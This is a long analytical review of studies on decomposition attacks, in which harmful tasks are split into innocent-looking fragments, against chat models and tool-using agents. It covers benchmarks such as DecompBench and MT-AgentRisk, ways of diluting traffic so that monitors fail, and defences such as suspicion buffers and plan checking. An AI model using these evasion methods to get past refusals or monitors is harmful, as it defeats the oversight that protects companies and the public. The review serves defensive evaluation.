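Brown and colleagues measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged as the detector becomes less strict.

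Suppose a detector gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful prompt with each harmless one gives six pairs. The harmful prompt has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on fragments, the latter not much better than chance. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the harmful and harmless prompts, its AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for fragments. This training gave the defender an advantage, because defenders would not normally have examples from the attacker's planner on the attacker's subject.

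In another respect, the test was harder for the detector than ordinary traffic, where most harmless requests have nothing to do with biology. The harmless prompts came from WMDP questions and the harmful ones from BSD questions, so the detector had to distinguish two sets of prompts on similar and sometimes sensitive subjects. Some of the trained detector's improvement may have come from recognising GPT-4.1's choice of topics or wording rather than harm. GPT-4.1 had rewritten every BSD question, and traces of those choices could have survived in the fragments.

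AUC is also of limited use to anyone running a detector because it doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose a detector catches 70% of fragments and flags 30% of harmless prompts, roughly what an AUC of 0.76 allows. If half of all prompts are fragments, 70% of the flags are correct. If there are 400 harmless prompts for every fragment, only about one flag in 170 is correct. An attacker can create this imbalance by sending many harmless requests. When Brown and colleagues simulated such an attacker, the trained guard model's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell towards zero.

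### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests together

A provider can judge users instead of single prompts. The simplest way is to show a monitor everything a user has sent, but a long history won't fit in the monitor's context. Brown and colleagues assume it has room for about 30 requests. If the monitor sees only the latest 30, an attacker can evade it by waiting until the earlier fragments have dropped out.

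Their alternative is a buffer for each user that holds the requests with the highest suspicion scores, regardless of when the user sent them. A language model reads the buffer together with each new request and decides whether the pattern looks harmful. If it does, the provider blocks the user's later requests. Suppose someone asks the company's agent for the three shop figures over a month, among 200 questions about opening hours. The latest 30 requests might include only one of the figures, but a buffer of the 30 highest-scoring requests would hold all three, because a sales figure is more sensitive than an opening time. If the 200 other questions were about wages and supplier prices, the buffer might leave out the shop figures. The method depends on fragments looking at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other requests.

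The buffer raised the AUC for decomposition attacks from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller trained guard model. The guard model was better at judging single prompts, but the larger model was better at reasoning over a list of them. The two kinds of AUC measure slightly different tasks, since one ranks prompts and the other ranks users. The user test also assumes the attacker is already partway through an attack.

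Precision better indicates how the buffer would perform in use. At a setting that caught 90% of the harmful cases, the detector without a buffer had a precision of 15.6% when one in ten of an attacker's prompts was harmful and 0.3% when one in a thousand was. With the buffer, precision stayed between 13.0% and 18.7%, even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. Dilution affected the detector much less with the buffer, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong.

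The paper lists a false-positive rate of 81% to 87% beside these figures, but each value is exactly one minus the precision, so it is the share of the detector's flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless traffic that it flagged. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 are attackers and the detector catches nine of them with a precision of 17%. It then also flags about 44 honest users, or 4% of them. If 100 of the 1,000 are attackers, the same precision and 90% catch rate mean about 440 flagged honest users, or 49%. Nobody can work out from the published precision how often the buffer would block an honest customer without knowing how many users in the test were attackers.

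The buffer also assumes that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* drops this assumption and groups related conversations from many contexts.

### From quiz answers to an agent's work

The percentages in the main table describe models from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Running the same questions on newer models would not be enough to update the results, because the weak model is out of date too. A question that Qwen2.5-7B could not answer may be easy for a newer model that runs on the same laptop, so a tester would also have to repeat the difficulty filter and replace the questions it removed.

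Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can also serve as a cheap, imperfect substitute for a person without expertise, so uplift over the model would give a rough idea of uplift over the person. But a person can search the web. The researchers criticise older tests because a web search can solve most of their tasks, yet none of the researchers' own filters removes questions that a search could answer. Some of the uplift they attribute to the strong model might therefore be available from a search engine.

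Choosing one of four options also differs greatly from carrying out a harmful task, because the correct answer is already on the page and the attacker needs only enough information to recognise it. An agent that has to alter a database or send a series of messages has no such list to choose from, and it usually can't make up for a refused step by guessing. Refusals of single fragments should therefore block harmful agent tasks more effectively than they blocked correct answers to these questions. However, an agent can also give an attacker access to files and accounts, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

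## Splitting office and software tasks for agents with tools

Kothamasu and colleagues tested how often refusals stop a harmful task when it is split into parts and an agent has to carry it out with tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated company. The agents use real software, including a PostgreSQL database, the code-hosting platform GitLab and the file-sharing service OwnCloud. Tasks involve 2.6 services on average, and in 11.1% of them the agent may also have to message simulated colleagues.

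### Tasks that can be divided

The quickest way to build such a test is to split existing tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues built their benchmark MT-AgentRisk this way in *Unsafer in Many Turns* (2026). They collected 365 tasks, nearly all from older safety tests, and had a model spread each one over several turns of a single conversation.

Kothamasu and colleagues object that many existing tasks don't divide cleanly into steps. If the forbidden task is to delete a shop's price list, one command does it. A tester who wants several steps has to add ones that no attacker would take, and one of the steps may still be an obvious deletion. A quarterly report naturally takes several steps, because someone has to find the figures, add them up and send the result to a manager, and each step needs the output of the one before.

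They therefore designed tasks with several dependent steps from the start. They first catalogued 335 actions that the software allows, such as reading a table or posting a message, and recorded what each one requires and produces. Then they wrote 101 templates by hand. Each template is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows show which steps depend on which others and never form a loop. The template for the quarterly report would be "find figures, combine them, share the result".

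A program then chose a suitable action for each step, so "share" might become a chat message in one task and an upload in another. It added some optional steps at random and inserted a conversion wherever one action's output didn't fit the next action. A rule removed duplicates, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected implausible combinations. GPT-4o turned the remaining graphs into written tasks, which the researchers checked by hand.

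Some templates produced many more tasks than others. Nine templates for financial crime produced about 56 tasks, while 29 templates for data theft produced at most 33. Tasks from one template share a structure, so an agent that fails one will probably fail others. The 253 tasks therefore provide less evidence than 253 unrelated tasks would.

The graphs also influence the test less than its design suggests, because the agents never receive the steps in them. Those steps are general actions such as "read a file", which can become objectionable once someone adds the name of a confidential file. A separate planner, also GPT-4o, therefore splits each written task from scratch. It sees only the task and a description of the environment, as an attacker would, and words the fragments so that none looks harmful. The graph makes it likely that a good division exists, but the quality of the fragments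 depends on GPT-4o.

### Checking the fragments

GPT-4o produced 1,522 fragments, about six per task. The three guard models screened them one at a time and labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% harmless. One person labelled a random sample of 150 fragments and agreed with the guard models on 94.7% to 98.7% of the labels.

Agreement this high is easy to reach when nearly all the labels are the same. Someone who marked all 150 fragments harmless without reading them would have agreed with each guard model about 97% of the time. A better check would have mixed in fragments known to be harmful and counted how many the guard models missed.

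The guard models also judged each fragment only by its wording. An agent that carries out a fragment reads the files and records the fragment refers to, so it may have evidence of harm that the guard models lacked.

Only about 3% of fragments were flagged, but they could affect a larger share of tasks, because a single refused fragment makes the whole task count as refused. Each guard model flagged between 41 and 53 fragments. If each fragment belonged to a different task, between 16% and 21% of tasks would contain one. The agents refused 1.8% to 16.6% of split tasks, so flagged fragments could in principle account for every refusal. Kothamasu and colleagues don't report whether the agents refused the fragments that the guard models flagged. That comparison would help to show whether agents ever refuse a split task because they have worked out its purpose, or only because one step looks bad.

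### Scoring from what the agent left behind

Each task has a list of checks, about four on average, that describe what a successful attack must change. In a harmless equivalent, an agent might have to add a new shop to a database, upload its price list and write a note to the manager. A program can check for the database row and the uploaded file, but a person or a model has to judge whether the note is convincing.

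In DecompBench, 74.9% of the checks use rules alone. In another 13.3%, a program extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content. In the remaining 11.8%, GPT-4o judges the record of the agent's actions. An attack succeeds only if every check passes. GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 91.3% of 150 sampled judgements. Since a typical task has about one check that GPT-4o judges, its errors could misclassify several per cent of tasks, but they couldn't produce differences of 40 points or more.

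Checking the final state can give a very different result from reading a record of the run. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on 356 tasks with real tools. For OpenAI's o3-mini, a judge model that read the record found unsafe behaviour in 72.7% of the tasks in which the agent reached the risky part, but rule-based checks of the final state found actual damage in only 32.3%. The judge also counted unfinished attempts as unsafe. But in 5.7% to 15.0% of tasks, depending on the agent, it called the run safe although the checks had found damage.

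Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude from these rates the 35% to 49% of tasks in which the agent failed before it met anything risky. DecompBench keeps such tasks in the total and counts them as capability failures. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for the same agent.

### Results for seven agents

Kothamasu and colleagues gave each agent the whole task in one request and, separately, the fragments in order. They cleared the conversation after every fragment but kept the agent's changes to the files and databases. They reset everything before the next task. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks, with capability failures in the last column.

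| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Capability failure, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
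| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 66.1 |

Six of the agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% on whole tasks to between 42.7% and 68.3% on split ones. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm for every agent.

Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks, so there were few refusals for splitting to prevent. Splitting doubled its success rate to 32.0%, but this was still the lowest of the seven models because the model failed two thirds of the split tasks without refusing them.

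The most capable agents didn't complete the most split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 points below GPT-5-mini's, and Opus 5's was 25 points below Haiku 4.5's. More frequent refusals account for 11 of the 20 points but only 8 of the 25. Kothamasu and colleagues read some of the runs and attribute the failures to overthinking. Some of these failures may instead have been caution, because the paper counts a refusal only when an agent explicitly declines. If an agent hesitates until it runs out of steps, the paper counts that as a capability failure.

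Li and colleagues examined the same question in their own benchmark. Of 302 runs that ended in neither success nor refusal, 74% ended this way for technical reasons, such as malformed commands. The rest included runs that the agent ended too early, some of which could have been unstated refusals.

The researchers ran the four larger models on DecompBench only once. They ran the three smaller models three times each, and because those results varied little, they avoided the cost of repeating the larger models' runs. With one run on 253 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and more if tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The 5.5-point difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, but the difference between either of them and GPT-5-mini is too large to be.

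GPT-4o split the tasks for every agent, and none of the repeated runs tested this planning step. Nobody measured how much the results would change with another planner or a second attempt by GPT-4o. A better planner might leave fewer gaps, which would turn some capability failures into successes. The planner also had to read every harmful task in full. GPT-4o runs on its provider's servers, so an attacker who copied this set-up would send the undisguised request to a company that could detect it.

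### Where the split attacks failed

Capability failures made up 67.9% to 97.2% of the failed split attacks, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted them into eight causes, and no cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures. Incorrect use of a service, such as a malformed command, was the most common cause for four of the seven agents. Other agents couldn't find the right table, produced a document with wrong values or kept repeating an error until they reached the step limit.

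Some failures came from the way the test passes information between fragments. Since the agent forgets the conversation, it has to save results in files to use later. In one run, an agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which every later step used. The agent reported success each time, but the final check found none of the required changes. Similarly, if the agent in the shop example wrote down the second figure as 71 instead of 17, it would add the numbers correctly but get 144 instead of 90, and it would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

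Failed attacks often came close to finishing. In the runs with GPT-5-mini, 57% of capability failures had their first error in the last third of the fragments. Across all its split tasks, that agent passed 87.4% of the checks but completed only 68.3% of the tasks. An attack that stops after five of six steps may already have copied or altered something, but it still counts as a failure in the success rate.

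The share of checks passed can also mislead, because it can include checks from tasks that the agent refused. Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks, yet passed 13.7% of all the checks, or about 140. Nine tasks with the usual four checks each would contain only about 36, so most of the passed checks must belong to tasks that it refused. Either the agent did part of the work before declining, or some checks pass even if the agent does nothing. Full success is the safer measure because it requires every check to pass.

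The share of tasks completed showed no consistent trend, up or down, as the number of fragments increased. If an agent completed each fragment independently with a probability of 94%, it would complete about 83% of three-fragment tasks, 69% of six-fragment tasks and 57% of nine-fragment tasks. The paper attributes the lack of a trend to differences between tasks with many fragments and tasks with few. The planner chose the number of fragments to suit each task, so the comparison mixes the effect of more steps with the effect of different work. Only one task had three fragments and only one had nine.

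A fair test would split the same task into different numbers of steps. Li and colleagues did this for 70 of their tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and success rose from 14.3% to 58.6% as they increased the number of turns to ten. Brown and colleagues also found a rise when they split questions more finely. But success also rose, though by less, when Li and colleagues kept the steps the same and inserted simple, unrelated requests between them. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the longer conversation rather than from finer splitting.

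### Easier steps as well as fewer refusals

The DecompBench results probably don't measure how much refusal training was limiting the agents, because there is little sign that the agents could complete the whole tasks but declined to. Five agents completed no whole task, although about 200 of their attempts ended without a refusal. GLM-5.3 completed seven of the 26 whole tasks that it didn't refuse.

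Those attempts may include a disproportionate number of failures, because an agent that gets stuck early might never get far enough to notice the harm and refuse. Qwen3-Coder-30B provides better evidence, because it attempted three quarters of the whole tasks. It completed 21% of the tasks it attempted whole and 33% of those it attempted split. If its success rate on attempted tasks had stayed at 21%, fewer refusals alone would have raised its overall success from 15.7% to about 20%, but it reached 32.0%. On this estimate, which assumes that the tasks it refused were no harder than the others, about three quarters of its gain came from the work being easier.

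The work was easier because the planner had done some of it. An agent given the whole task is told only the result and has to find out which services to use and in what order, while an agent given the fragments receives instructions. A tester could measure this help separately by writing harmless tasks with the same graphs, such as the quarterly report, and giving them to the agents whole and split. The agents would not be refusing anything, so any difference would be due to difficulty. Kothamasu and colleagues did not include this control.

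An attacker doesn't care which of the two effects is larger. A developer should, because better refusals can undo only one of them.

The unguarded Llama model, used as the weak-model control, failed every whole task, which shows that the tasks require some skill as well as willingness. But the researchers never gave it the fragments, so the control doesn't show that an attacker still needs the guarded agent once a planner has split the task. Jones and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both ran their weak models on split work for this reason. If the Llama model could complete, say, 30% of the split tasks, the guarded agents' contribution would be that much smaller. It passed only 5.9% of the checks on whole tasks, so it may well be too weak even for the fragments.

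### Splitting or forgetting

DecompBench splits the task and also clears the conversation between fragments, so the agent has no record of the earlier ones. Either change, or both, could explain the fall in refusals. Clearing the conversation is realistic because an attacker can open a new session or account for every fragment. The combined result is therefore a fair estimate of what that attacker could do, but developers can't use it to tell whether an agent with a longer memory would be safer.

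What's missing is a comparison in which the agent receives the same fragments in one continuous conversation. It's unclear whether the attacks would succeed more or less often that way. With the earlier steps in its context, the agent might recognise the purpose and refuse, but it would also be less likely to lose a value between steps, so it might complete more of the attacks it didn't refuse.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models in two scenarios, keeping the steps the same and varying only how they were delivered. They counted a run as successful if the attacker obtained at least half of what the goal required. Success averaged 18.7% when one prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps arrived one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session.

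About 7 points of the rise therefore came from spreading the steps over turns and 11 from separating the sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures at each stage, which fits the idea that an agent judges a step more leniently if it can't see the others. But the way the steps were delivered hardly affected two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Repeating each combination 20 times reduces the random error, but the test covered only two scenarios, so other tasks might give different results. The single prompt also listed the steps separately, so the 18.7% success rate is not for an undivided task.

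MT-AgentRisk shows that splitting a task across turns can lower an agent's refusal rate even when the agent keeps the whole conversation in context. Its sequences average 3.2 turns. The percentages in the table are out of the 365 tasks.

| Agent | Refused, one request | Refused, several turns | Completed, one request | Completed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.3 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 39.7 |
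| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6 | 15.4 | 44.7 | 71.8 |
| Seed-1.6 | 21.9 | 9.6 | 63.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 6.0 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 34.0 | 7.7 | 55.1 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 76.2 | 84.9 |

On average, refusals fell from 33% to 15% and success rose by 16 points. The attack can therefore work even when the agent can still see the earlier conversation. However, GPT-5.2 still refused half the tasks, so keeping the conversation visible can provide considerable protection.

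*Helpful to a Fault* used an automated attacker to test agents over several turns and also reports substantially higher completion than with single prompts. The attacker adapts each message to the agent's previous answer, so part of the gain may come from persistence.

MT-AgentRisk tests splitting less directly than its description suggests, because only 30.4% of its sequences divide the harmful task into parts. The other 69.6% leave the task intact and conceal it behind an extra step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4% of the divided tasks and 73.2% of the concealed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. A model chose the method for each task, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but concealment evidently works about as well without division. For DecompBench, GPT-4o both divides tasks and conceals them with methods adapted from Li and colleagues, so some of the fall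 in refusals there may come from the wording of the fragments. A test could check this by having GPT-4o split the tasks in plain language.

Different planners produced similar results in MT-AgentRisk. On 100 tasks, sequences written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by Qwen3-Coder both made agents less safe, though Claude's succeeded slightly more often. Four human experts, who hadn't seen the researchers' methods, then split 25 tasks each and raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39% to 93%. The model planner had reached 88% on a different set of 100 tasks, so the results don't settle whether people or models plan better. That set seems to have been easy for the attacker, since attacks on the same agent succeeded on only 72% of all 365 tasks.

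Seeing the earlier conversation made models more careful in one study. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models 75 cybersecurity requests, both directly and at the end of a dialogue that worked through the task in stages. The models complied fully with 74.2% of the direct requests and 57.2% of the staged ones. Of the 105 answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of the 298 answers that stayed compliant.

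These models had no tools, and the dialogue contained the original request, so the purpose was visible from the start, whereas a decomposition attack hides it. Compliance with plainly harmless requests also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200, so some of the extra refusals were mistakes. Compliance didn't fall for every model, and it rose for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The result is still consistent with the others, because earlier messages can help a model refuse if they reveal the goal, and a planner tries to write messages that don't reveal it.

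### The same three agents on three benchmarks

Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of their agents on the two older benchmarks, so that the benchmarks could be compared using the same models. From OpenAgentSafety they used only the 99 tasks in which the user openly states a harmful purpose. In the other tasks, the user means no harm, and the risk comes from careless work or a manipulative colleague. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

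| Agent | OpenAgentSafety, whole | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, several turns | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 24.2 | 46.0 | 24.4 | 88.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.3 | 54.5 | 19.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.1 | 20.3 | 7.4 | 23.8 | 1.8 |

To test whether splitting a task gets around refusals, a benchmark needs tasks that agents refuse when given whole. For GPT-5-mini and Haiku 4.5, DecompBench meets this condition far better than OpenAgentSafety and MT-AgentRisk do. In OpenAgentSafety, the agents declined fewer than a third of the openly harmful tasks, so splitting could have bypassed few refusals. GPT-5-mini completed 58.6% of the OpenAgentSafety tasks and 32.6% of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when each was given as a single request, but none of the DecompBench tasks.

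Kothamasu and colleagues conclude that their whole tasks are more harmful and their fragments more innocent. Both are plausible, and other design choices would push the results in the same direction. DecompBench's task descriptions state the harmful outcome outright, so it is easy to recognise. A real attacker who tried a single request first would probably word it less bluntly and meet fewer refusals, so the fall from about 90% to 6% may overstate how much splitting helps. Each fragment also went to an agent with no memory of the others. The paper doesn't specify whether the MT-AgentRisk runs kept the conversation history, as the original study did. If they did, memory could explain part of the gap between 24.4% and 5.7% for GPT-5-mini.

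### A defence that relies on the conversation

Li and colleagues also tested ToolShield, a method for making agents more alert to harm spread over turns. Before deployment, the agent reads a new tool's documentation and invents harmful uses for it, both in single requests and in sequences. It tries these out in an isolated environment and summarises each run as a short piece of guidance. The agent then receives all of this guidance whenever it works, with no retraining.

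Across the six agents, success on the multi-turn tasks fell by 30 points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 71.8% to 21.9%, but for Gemini 3 Flash only from 78.9% to 59.7%. The method also reduced the success of the human experts' sequences from 93% to 18%. An existing set of filters called LlamaFirewall lowered success by only about 3 points in a comparison on 100 tasks.

A second model that reviewed the agent's whole record of actions did about as well as ToolShield. On 100 tasks, it cut the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 88% to 16%, while ToolShield cut it to 15% and the two together cut it to 7%. The reviewing model cost nearly twice as much to run because it needed an extra call at every step.

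The guidance caused no refusals in 170 general, harmless tasks, though the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones are the most likely to cause false alarms, and the researchers had only ten of these, all written by a model.

In all of these tests, the agent had access to the whole conversation. In one published example, the agent without ToolShield retrieves content and then posts it, while the agent with ToolShield refuses because it recognises the progression from retrieving to posting. In DecompBench's set-up, the agent would no longer have a record of the retrieval when asked to post. Guidance about suspicious single steps might still help, but guidance about sequences would not unless something outside the agent kept the earlier requests. Neither group has tested ToolShield under those conditions.

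## When the agent's own planning step divides the task

In DecompBench and similar tests, a planner outside the agent splits the task. But some agents split tasks themselves with an orchestrator, a model that turns a request into a plan and hands each step to a subagent. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one ordinary-sounding business request can lead an orchestrator to write a plan that breaks company policy even though each step looks acceptable.

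Suppose an employee of the company with three shops asks for a sales summary to go out with the customer newsletter. The orchestrator plans three steps: read the sales files, write the summary and send it to the newsletter list. Employees are allowed to take each step. But the summary contains the confidential total, and a filter that checks only the instruction to send "the summary" cannot detect it.

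In the study, the attacker is an insider with ordinary access whose only action is to send one request. An honest employee could send the same request, and the plan would still break policy.

A tester who divides a task in advance can choose the fragments and hide the goal from the agent. When the agent's own planner divides the task, the system has the request and the complete plan before it acts, which gives the defender an advantage. The test also doesn't show that splitting bypassed a refusal, because the system refused nothing. The input filter flagged none of the requests, and the orchestrator wrote a plan for every one. Ahad and colleagues had a model rate the harm of a blunter version of each request, and every version scored 4 out of 5, but a harm rating doesn't show that the agent would have refused.

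### Ten of fourteen plans

The main test had 14 scenarios: six in finance, five in information security and three in human resources. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote the requests and acted as the orchestrator. Every plan had three steps, for a total of 42.

Two small language models judged the complete plans against company policy. Llama 3.1 8B gave each plan a score from 1 to 5, and Mistral 7B could call a plan unsafe only if it cited the clause that the plan broke. An attack counted as successful if the request passed the input filter, two classifiers passed every step, Llama scored the plan at least 4 and Mistral called it unsafe. The blunter version also had to score at least 4 for harm. Ten of the 14 scenarios (the reported 71%) met all these conditions. Four were in finance, four in security and two in human resources.

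One of the two human resources cases is doubtful, because the paper's results mark it as one where a single step already showed the violation. Without it, the count is nine of 14, or 64%.

Ten successes in only 14 scenarios give a wide 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, from 42% to 92%. Ahad and colleagues also got ten of 14 when they made the models' output more random, but rerunning the same scenarios doesn't narrow this interval.

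The interval also assumes that the 14 requests are a random sample of some larger group. But the researchers chose scenarios in which a violation was possible, and for each scenario they kept whichever of three candidate requests scored best for plausibility, passing filters and dividing into steps. The 14 are therefore not a sample of ordinary business requests, and the abstract's statement that 71% of enterprise requests produce such plans goes well beyond the data.

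The study used prompted models to simulate the agents, so no agent carried out a plan in a real company system. In a real system, some of the ten plans might have failed because the agents lacked the ability to complete them, as happened with many split tasks in DecompBench.

Ahad and colleagues argue that better orchestrators will make the problem worse. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced gpt-oss-20b, only five scenarios succeeded. But the smaller model produced just nine plans, so its success rate per plan was 56%, and chance could explain the difference from gpt-oss-20b's 71%. The argument is plausible up to a point, because a model has to be able to write a plan before it can write a harmful one. A much stronger model might also notice that its plan breaks policy, and a comparison of two small models can't rule that out.

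### Which classifiers the steps passed

The detailed results don't support the abstract's further claim that every step passed six families of classifier. PromptGuard was run on whole plans, and the other five classifiers were run on single steps. The harmless plans came from eight requests that stayed within policy.

| Classifier | Flagged in the 14 attack plans | Flagged in the 8 harmless plans |
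|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first version | 0 of 42 steps | 0 of 24 steps |
| KoalaAI moderation | 0 of 42 steps | 0 of 24 steps |
| ToxBERT | 0 of 42 steps | 0 of 24 steps |
| Aegis | 0 of 42 steps | 0 of 24 steps |
| WildGuard | 16 of 42 steps | 7 of 24 steps |
| PromptGuard | 11 of 14 plans | 8 of 8 plans |

Four of the six classifiers flagged none of the steps. WildGuard flagged 16, but never the third step of a plan, so at least eight of the 14 plans contained a flagged step. Its flags were of little use because it also flagged 29% of the harmless steps. None of the six classifiers could reliably distinguish the attack plans from the harmless ones.

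This result is less surprising given that general-purpose classifiers look for things like toxic text or attempts to manipulate a model. They don't have a particular company's rules, such as a requirement for approval before client data is sent outside the company. The judges of the complete plans used the company's policy, so the comparison changes both how much of the plan the detector reads and what information it has about the rules.

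Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no better classifier of single steps could close the gap. They define a fragmentation score for a plan $P$ with steps $T_i$:

$$\text{FS}(P) = 1 - \max_{i,c} f_c(T_i),$$

where $f_c(T_i)$ is the suspicion score that classifier $c$ gives to step $T_i$. If the most suspicious step scores 0.2, the plan scores 0.8. A classifier that blocks steps scoring 0.5 or more would let this plan through.

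The proof takes the scores of the existing classifiers as given, but a better classifier would produce different scores. Its conclusion holds when the steps are truly innocuous, as with the three shop figures. For the 14 scenarios, the paper's own results suggest that some steps were not. When the Llama judge read steps one at a time, it gave at least one step a 4 in 12 of the 14 plans, and 4 was the score that counted against a complete plan. In a separate analysis, the same model found a violation within a single step in all 14. Some of these may be false alarms, since the judge also objected to 36% of the versions written to comply with policy.

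### Checking the plan before any step runs

The proposed defence checks the finished plan before the orchestrator sends any step to a subagent. It uses fixed rules to trace where sensitive data would go, a method called taint tracking or information-flow control. The rules look for plans that would send data outside the company, retrieve more data than the task needs, deploy changes without approval, or combine fields in a way that could identify a person.

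In the newsletter example, each shop's figure would get its own label. Anything computed from a figure inherits its label, so the summary carries all three. The instruction to send the summary looks harmless by itself, but the labels show that the summary draws on the files. A rule could then forbid any message to outsiders that carries all three labels, which would stop the plan at its last step.

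Next, the Mistral judge classifies the complete plan as "unsafe", "safe" or "uncertain". Ahad and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting plans whose "unsafe" probability exceeds 0.85 and sending borderline cases to a person. Only four of the ten successful attacks exceeded 0.85. The other six would have needed a human reviewer, including two with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.23. The orchestrator was no substitute for a separate judge, since it flagged none of its own 14 plans when prompted to review them without further context.

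*CaMeLoT* uses a stricter form of plan checking. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, designed it mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The agent writes its plan as a short program, and the software turns this into a map of every state the program could reach. Each value gets a label showing how far to trust its source, and a value built from several others takes the least trusted label among them. A model checker, a program that examines every path through the map, then tests rules such as

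$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{message sent} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted}).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path where this happens, and the agent can revise the plan before using any tool. Ahad and colleagues' rules are simpler and depend partly on keywords. They missed one of the ten successful attacks because its plan didn't contain the expected words.

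### Full detection and no false positives

The judge and the data-flow rules together reportedly detected all ten attacks, with no false positives. The judge detected all ten by definition, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge had classified the plan as unsafe. The data-flow rules played no part in that definition, so their detection of nine of the ten attacks is a better test. Even if the combined result had been independent of the definition, ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%.

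The four plans left out of the ten also cast doubt on the perfect record. The Llama judge scored all four at 4 or more, the Mistral judge's results were uncertain, and the data-flow rules flagged three. If all four broke policy, the combined defence caught 13 of 14 attacks. If none did, the rules wrongly flagged three of 12 harmless plans. The record stays perfect only if the three flagged plans broke policy and the fourth did not.

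The Mistral judge flagged none of the eight harmless plans, but with so few plans its true false-positive rate could be as high as 37%. It also cleared five compliant plans that the Llama judge had wrongly flagged. Including those gives zero false positives in 13 plans and lowers the upper limit to about 25%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need nearly 370 harmless plans with no false positives. The study had set a target in advance of no more than 40%, so the judge would still have passed with three false positives in eight.

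Other evidence suggests that plan checks can block many harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran *CaMeLoT* on 97 tasks that contained no attack, and it blocked at least 17. The agent could not revise a blocked plan in that test, so the rate might be lower in practice.

### Is plan-level checking necessary and sufficient?

Checking a plan before any step runs can't be sufficient if agents depart from their plans, though Ahad and colleagues conclude that it is "both necessary and sufficient". *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested plan checking on 50 airline-service tasks, again without attacks. Checking plans against formal rules raised the share of runs without a violation only from 74% to 80% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 54% to 56% with Gemini 3 Flash.

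With a monitor that also compared each tool call with the calls already made, both models reached 100%. That figure follows largely from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. But checking the plan alone brought only small gains, which shows that a checked plan doesn't guarantee a safe run.

A plan also lacks facts that some policies depend on. Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of 28 existing security policies from the plan alone. The other six depended on information available only at run time, such as who could read a shared file.

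The claim that plan checking is necessary is also weak. The Llama judge's results suggest that someone who knows the policy might catch many of these plans from a single step. A monitor that kept the labels from earlier steps could also act later. In the newsletter example, the damage occurs when the agent sends the summary, so the monitor could still block that step after the first two had run. Ahad and colleagues argue that run-time systems such as CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* extends, act too late because each step looks clean alone. But according to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL records the source and permitted readers of every value and checks them at each tool call. Ahad and colleagues report no test of CaMeL on their scenarios.

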